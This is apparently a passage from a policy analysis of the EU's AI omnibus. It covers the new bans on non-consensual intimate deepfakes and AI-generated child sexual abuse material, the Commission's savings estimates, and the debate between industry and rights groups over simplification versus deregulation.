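Parliament and the Council justify the new bans by citing the spread of "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a realistic nude, and of AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. In the recitals, they describe intimate images made without consent as sexual violence, particularly against women, and argue that AI enables this abuse on a large scale.

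One of the law's two new bans covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material as EU criminal law defines it, including wholly synthetic material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026.

A provider may not market a system if generating such material is its intended purpose. This rules out nudification apps unless the provider has a reliable way to establish that the person pictured has consented, though consent is irrelevant for child sexual abuse material.

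The other part of the test is for systems with a legitimate purpose, such as general image generators. A provider breaks the law if two conditions hold together:

- the system's design makes the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification by the user;
- the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent that outcome reliably and to correct misuse that the provider observes or others report.

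An image generator that refuses such requests, filters its output and responds to reports of abuse should remain legal even if a determined user gets past the filter once, but one that undresses people whenever a user rephrases the request is illegal. Under a recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Providers will therefore have to improve their safeguards as better methods appear.

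Models that anyone can download are harder to judge because a user may retrain one to remove its safeguards, and the provider cannot switch off the copy. The provider is not responsible for what users achieve through "significant technical modification", but the law does not define how much retraining is significant. Authorities should consider how the provider released the model when they judge what it should do after someone has circumvented the safeguards.

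Deployers violate the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of generating the banned material. A photographer who uses a poorly protected image generator for landscapes does not violate it, nor does a company that produces a banned image by accident. Someone who uses a nudification app for private purposes is not a deployer under the AI Act, so only other laws, including criminal law, can apply.

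The legislators also kept the bans narrow to protect freedom of expression. The ban on intimate images does not cover cartoons, medical images made with the patient's consent or changes to the background of an existing intimate picture. The ban on child sexual abuse material allows lawful police work and tests of a system's safeguards.

Violating either ban carries the Act's highest maximum fine. The AI Office enforces the bans against very large platforms that build image generators into their services, while national authorities enforce them against small app developers that use another company's model.

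## Competitiveness or deregulation: the arguments

The Commission calls the AI omnibus simplification, while most of its critics call it deregulation. Simplification makes the same protection cheaper to deliver, for example by letting a company file one report instead of two, whereas deregulation reduces the protection, for example by abolishing the report. A single measure can do some of both. A shorter entry in the EU database, for instance, saves providers work but gives the public less information. *A Digital Omnibus*, Skiotytė's study for Parliament's internal market committee, similarly distinguishes administrative simplification from changes to the safeguards.

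The Commission says that its changes are simplification. The *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), the analysis that accompanied the proposal, describes the amendments as technical and states that they preserve the same standard of protection for fundamental rights.

### The case for competitiveness

Supporters of the AI omnibus argue that Europe lags behind in AI and that regulation is a significant cause. They say that compliance costs burden smaller companies most, and that the omnibus cuts those costs without lowering protection.

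Few people dispute that Europe lags in AI. Fattahi (2025), in *EU's AI Regulatory Pivot*, puts AI investment in 2024 at €19 billion in the EU and $109 billion in the United States, more than five times as much. Adoption is also far below the EU's target of 75% of companies by 2030. The Commission puts it at 13.5% among companies with at least ten employees.

It is harder to show that regulation is to blame. The Commission cites a 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, for the view that accumulated rules have sometimes done harm. Draghi also blamed other things, such as a shortage of risk capital, and Fattahi adds the loss of AI specialists to other countries. The high-risk rules had not begun to apply when the Commission made its proposal, so they can hardly explain why Europe was already behind in 2024. The prospect of these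 rules may have put off some investors, but that effect is difficult to measure.

Some researchers expect the AI Act to slow innovation. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) cites Luca Holst and colleagues, who found that certain transparency requirements may affect innovation and asked legislators to define terms such as "transparency". Clearer definitions would help companies without removing any protections.

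The Commission's own consultations suggest that companies had more trouble with unclear rules than with strict ones. In a survey of 44 companies that had pledged to apply parts of the Act early, 75% named ambiguous requirements and a lack of guidance as a challenge. Of the 106 companies on the small-business panel, 30% had difficulty working out which rules applied to them, while 12% mentioned limited resources and 8% bureaucracy or duplication.

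Companies and business associations sent 63% of the roughly 500 responses to the call for evidence, while trade unions sent 2% and consumer organisations under 2%. Even so, respondents from every group asked for targeted changes to the AI Act rather than a major overhaul.

Smaller companies have good reason to complain about fixed costs, because technical documentation takes about as much work whether a provider sells its CV sorter to ten employers or ten thousand. Start-ups and small AI companies raised similar complaints in the European AI Forum's *Digital Omnibus (Digital Package on Simplification)* (2025), citing overlapping transparency duties, duplicate documentation and uneven enforcement between member states. Their complaints covered the EU's digital laws as a whole, however, while the AI omnibus deals almost only with the AI Act. Many associations of small companies also asked the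 Commission not to change essential rules, because those rules let them compete on equal terms.

### How the Commission calculated the savings

The Commission estimated that its proposal would save €297.2 million to €433.2 million a year. That is about 1% of the €37.5 billion the Commission wants to cut from recurring administrative costs across all EU law by the end of its term. The staff document breaks the estimate into five items.

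| Proposed change | Calculation | Saving per year | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of companies' AI literacy duty | 222,750 companies × €1,000 | €222.75 million | A weaker duty remains |
| High-risk rules wait for standards | 34% of €200–600 million in compliance and verification costs | €68–204 million | Fixed dates instead |
| AI Office supervises more systems | 62 fewer public posts × €60,000 | €3.7 million | Yes, with more exceptions |
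| Simpler documentation for small mid-caps | 1,250 companies × €2,000 | €2.5 million | Yes |
| No registration of systems that providers judge not high-risk | 1,485 companies × €100 | €148,500 | Shorter registration remains |

AI literacy accounts for between half and three quarters of the total estimated savings, and the Commission assumed a cost of €1,000 per company. In the survey, 36% of respondents put the annual cost at up to €10,000 and 28% put it higher. The Commission chose a much lower figure because large companies were overrepresented in the survey and many companies would train their staff anyway. The final law keeps a weaker duty, so companies may still save something, but less than the full amount.

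The evidence for the saving from the delay is even weaker. The Commission asked the same companies how much more compliance would cost without standards. A fifth of respondents expected an increase of over 80%, 13% expected 50–80%, 27% expected 20–50%, and the rest gave no figure. The percentages imply that only 15 or 30 companies answered. The average is 34% if those who gave no figure are counted as expecting no increase, so the Commission may have underestimated the extra cost.

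This calculation also assumes that the rules start only when standards or other tools are ready. The final law sets fixed dates instead, so providers will still have to pay the extra cost if the standards are missing in December 2027. Until then, they can put off the whole cost of compliance, not just the extra third. This saves them more, but it does so by delaying the protection rather than making it cheaper to provide.

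Smaller companies gain less than the Commission suggested. Eunews (2025) reported at the launch that concessions for small companies and small mid-caps, including simpler documentation, would save at least €225 million a year. In the staff document, simpler documentation saves small mid-caps €2.5 million. The €225 million matches the sum of that saving and the saving on AI literacy, a duty that also covered large companies. Even the €2.5 million looks too high, because the Commission's stated assumptions yield about 520 affected companies, not 1,250. The Commission also expected about 7,000 smaller companies to benefit from simpler quality management, but did not estimate the savings in euros.

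The proposal to end registration for systems that providers judge not high-risk was the smallest item, but it caused one of the largest disputes. It would have saved €148,500 a year across the EU, or €100 per company. In February 2026, 60 organisations, public authorities and individuals wrote to the legislators to defend the requirement, according to EDRi's *AI Omnibus* (2026). The saving was so small that the Commission had a weak case for removing the public record.

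The Commission was less consistent about protection than about savings. In the proposal, it did not expect the AI omnibus to change the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because the scope and requirements stayed the same. In the accompanying staff document, officials accepted that later dates could delay the benefits for those rights, but considered this proportionate because the rules might otherwise be unworkable or extremely expensive. That is a serious argument for a delay, but it involves accepting that people would have less protection in the meantime.

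### The campaign to stop the clock

In early July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, publicly asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the AI Act for two years. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules threatened Europe's AI ambitions. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied that there would be "no stop the clock", "no grace period" and "no pause", according to Uuk in *The EU AI Act Newsletter*.

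On 9 July, 43 associations asked three commissioners not to give in to calls to delay or reopen the AI Act, as reported in Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify*. In their letter, the 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), they welcomed efforts to make digital law more coherent but argued that the first omnibus package of that year had "significantly diluted" the EU's laws on corporate sustainability.

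Four months later, the Commission proposed a delay after all. Critics see this as a concession to industry. The Commission says it proposed the delay because standards and authorities were not ready on time. They were late, and companies of all sizes had complained about this in the Commission's consultations. Both accounts fit the sequence of events.

The US government was also pressing Europe to regulate less. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. Fattahi attributes the Commission's retreat to American pressure and Chinese competition, though the Commission gave neither as a reason for the delay. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has since defended regulation against US objections. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, she argues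 that regulation can build the trust that innovation depends on.

### The case that it is deregulation

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations, has made the most detailed case against the omnibus. *AI Omnibus deal*, which EDRi wrote after the May 2026 agreement, calls it "a deregulation file presented as simplification". EDRi objects to the delay, the shorter registration entries and the special rule for machinery. EDRi thinks the Commission should have supported the original Act with guidance, money and timely standards instead of reopening it.

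The Commission replies that it is doing both. It has opened a help desk for companies and promised many guidelines. It also argues that the AI Office will enforce the rules more effectively because it can coordinate its supervision of AI on very large platforms with enforcement of the Digital Services Act. EDRi's alternative would have been hard to carry out by August 2026, since neither guidance nor money could have produced a full set of standards within a few months, but it is a stronger criticism of the preceding two years.

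EDRi's wider worry is that reopening a law before it applies sets a precedent, because companies that lost the first debate can then treat the implementation period as a second chance. The Commission's plans give some support to this worry. It describes the digital package as a first step, and on the same day it launched a "Digital Fitness Check" to find out where the EU's digital laws need further adjustment. The Commission says the check will examine how the rules affect competitiveness and need not lead to weaker protection.

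Amnesty International and 39 other organisations asked the legislators to reject the AI omnibus in April 2026. Amnesty International's *Open Letter* also objected that all three institutions' negotiating positions would leave equality bodies and other public bodies that protect fundamental rights less able to request documents directly from companies and public institutions. The signatories feared that this would make the bodies less independent. The Commission presented the change as a way to improve cooperation between authorities and spare companies duplicate requests.

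The critics also opposed Parliament's plan to move more products, especially medical devices, out of the Act's direct scope. They largely got their way, because the final law moved only machinery.

Consumer organisations were among the opponents from the start. The European consumer organisation BEUC joined the July 2025 letter and set out its position in *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Consumer groups had told the Commission that slowing down would discourage companies from investing in compliance. Companies that prepared for August 2026 before the date was moved have some reason to agree.

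Machinery has been the main issue for trade unions since adoption. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026), officials of the European Trade Union Confederation, describe a forklift whose AI should brake before a collision but fails to recognise a person. Without a record of what went wrong, neither the driver nor a safety representative can tell whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. They accept that manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards until the new machinery rules arrive, but object that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee.

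If the Commission writes the machinery rules by its August 2028 deadline, forklift drivers will not wait longer than users of other products. Ståhl and Romani also warn that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude AI-supported braking, but the adopted definition still covers it because the system's purpose is to prevent collisions.

Organisations that focus on advanced AI had less to object to, because the AI omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI and publishes *The EU AI Act Newsletter*, did not sign the April letter. In October 2026, its newsletter covered criticism that the Commission's enforcement was slow and had limited resources. The omnibus makes resources more important, because the Commission expected the AI Office to supervise at least 230 AI systems, up to 100 more within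 large platforms and hundreds of smaller ones.

The delay affects advanced AI when a company builds it into a high-risk system. The developer of a large language model already has duties under the Act, but a hiring agent built on that model doesn't have to meet the high-risk requirements until December 2027.

### Criticism of the companion omnibus

Some of the harshest criticism concerns the companion omnibus on data protection, data and cybersecurity rules. In Amnesty International's *Joint statement*, 127 organisations and trade unions warned of "the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history". The statement predates the publication of both Commission proposals and mostly concerns the GDPR and the rules against tracking people's devices. On the AI Act, the signatories feared that companies could exempt their systems without even the authorities knowing. The published AI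 proposal did not go that far, since authorities could still have asked to see a provider's reasoning.

The privacy activist Max Schrems was also talking about data when he warned of an AI "land grab" (*Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes*, The Irish Times, 2026). He fears that everything people have ever entered into digital systems will become "fair game" for AI companies. The AI omnibus gives companies no such general right. Its exception for sensitive data covers only detecting and correcting bias, though EDRi worries that the two laws together could make the use of such data routine.

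The French think tank Renaissance Numérique (2026) is concerned that the delay and the early relaxation of some duties may weaken the AI Act in practice. It has "even deeper concerns" about the new definition of personal data proposed in the companion omnibus, which it expects to create legal uncertainty and which could narrow the reach of the GDPR.

### The missing impact assessment

The Commission normally assesses the effects of a major proposal and compares it with alternatives before publishing it, but it did not do so for the AI omnibus. It argued that the amendments were technical, that legislators had already agreed on the underlying rules, and that there were no policy options it could meaningfully compare.

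The April letter called the procedure "deeply flawed" and accused the Commission of ignoring its own "Better Regulation" rules on evidence and consultation. The negotiations support part of this criticism. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates and shorter registration entries, and the Commission could have compared the costs of these alternatives and their effects on people's rights.

The Commission can cite its consultations and the staff document, which contains the savings estimate and a short discussion of rights. It published the document with the proposal, so legislators had it throughout the negotiations. But the call for evidence closed five weeks before the proposal appeared, and the discussion of rights mostly refers to the impact assessment for the original Act. That assessment did not cover the AI literacy duty, because Parliament and the Council added it later.

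The European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, has examined similar complaints about other laws. Her *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026) confirmed a finding of maladministration in how the Commission prepared urgent proposals on corporate sustainability, migrant smuggling and farming. The Commission's departments had less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the draft sustainability proposal.

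Her finding does not cover the AI omnibus. In those three cases, the Commission skipped steps because it considered the proposals urgent, whereas it justified the missing assessment for the AI omnibus mainly by calling the changes technical. It also held a public call for evidence, but Anjinho doubts that such a call is enough, because it takes place before the Commission has worked out its preferred options.

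The Commission says it had objective reasons for urgency in the three cases. It also says the Better Regulation rules are not legally binding. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, responds that institutions should follow the rules they set for themselves. The Commission has promised to record and explain future exceptions. Anjinho closed the cases in June 2026 but remained concerned that urgent lawmaking could become the norm.

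She also left open what will happen to "targeted initiatives", a category the Commission introduced in April 2026 for changes that make a law work better without significantly altering its aims. The Commission describes the AI omnibus in almost the same terms, so future proposals like it may fall into this category. It is unclear how much assessment they would then need.

### The case that it simplifies too little

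Business groups supported a delay but wanted more from the law, or a different procedure. Luxembourg's industry federation, FEDIL, objected in its *Position paper Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that tying the start date to the standards would not give companies enough stability. The final law addressed this by setting fixed dates. The technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2026) wanted legislators to settle the delay separately from the rest and to put implementation before new provisions. The legislators instead negotiated everything together and added two bans.

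Adoption satisfied neither side. In July, Stan (2026) reported in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry found the EU's deregulation drive too slow, while digital rights groups thought it went too far.

Raposo, the legal scholar who thinks the original Act regulates too much, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in September 2026. The provider of a CV sorter must meet essentially the same requirements in December 2027 that it would have faced in August 2026. Raposo complains that this leaves the burden in place, while the Commission defends the changes on the grounds that the same requirements keep protection intact.

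EDRi, which wants to keep those requirements, also denies that the law is simpler. Its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) argues that the changes make the Act less consistent across sectors and more dependent on future standards and guidance. In the case of machinery, for example, a manufacturer of industrial robots and lifts would have found the AI requirements for both in the original Act, but from August 2028 it will have to look in two laws.
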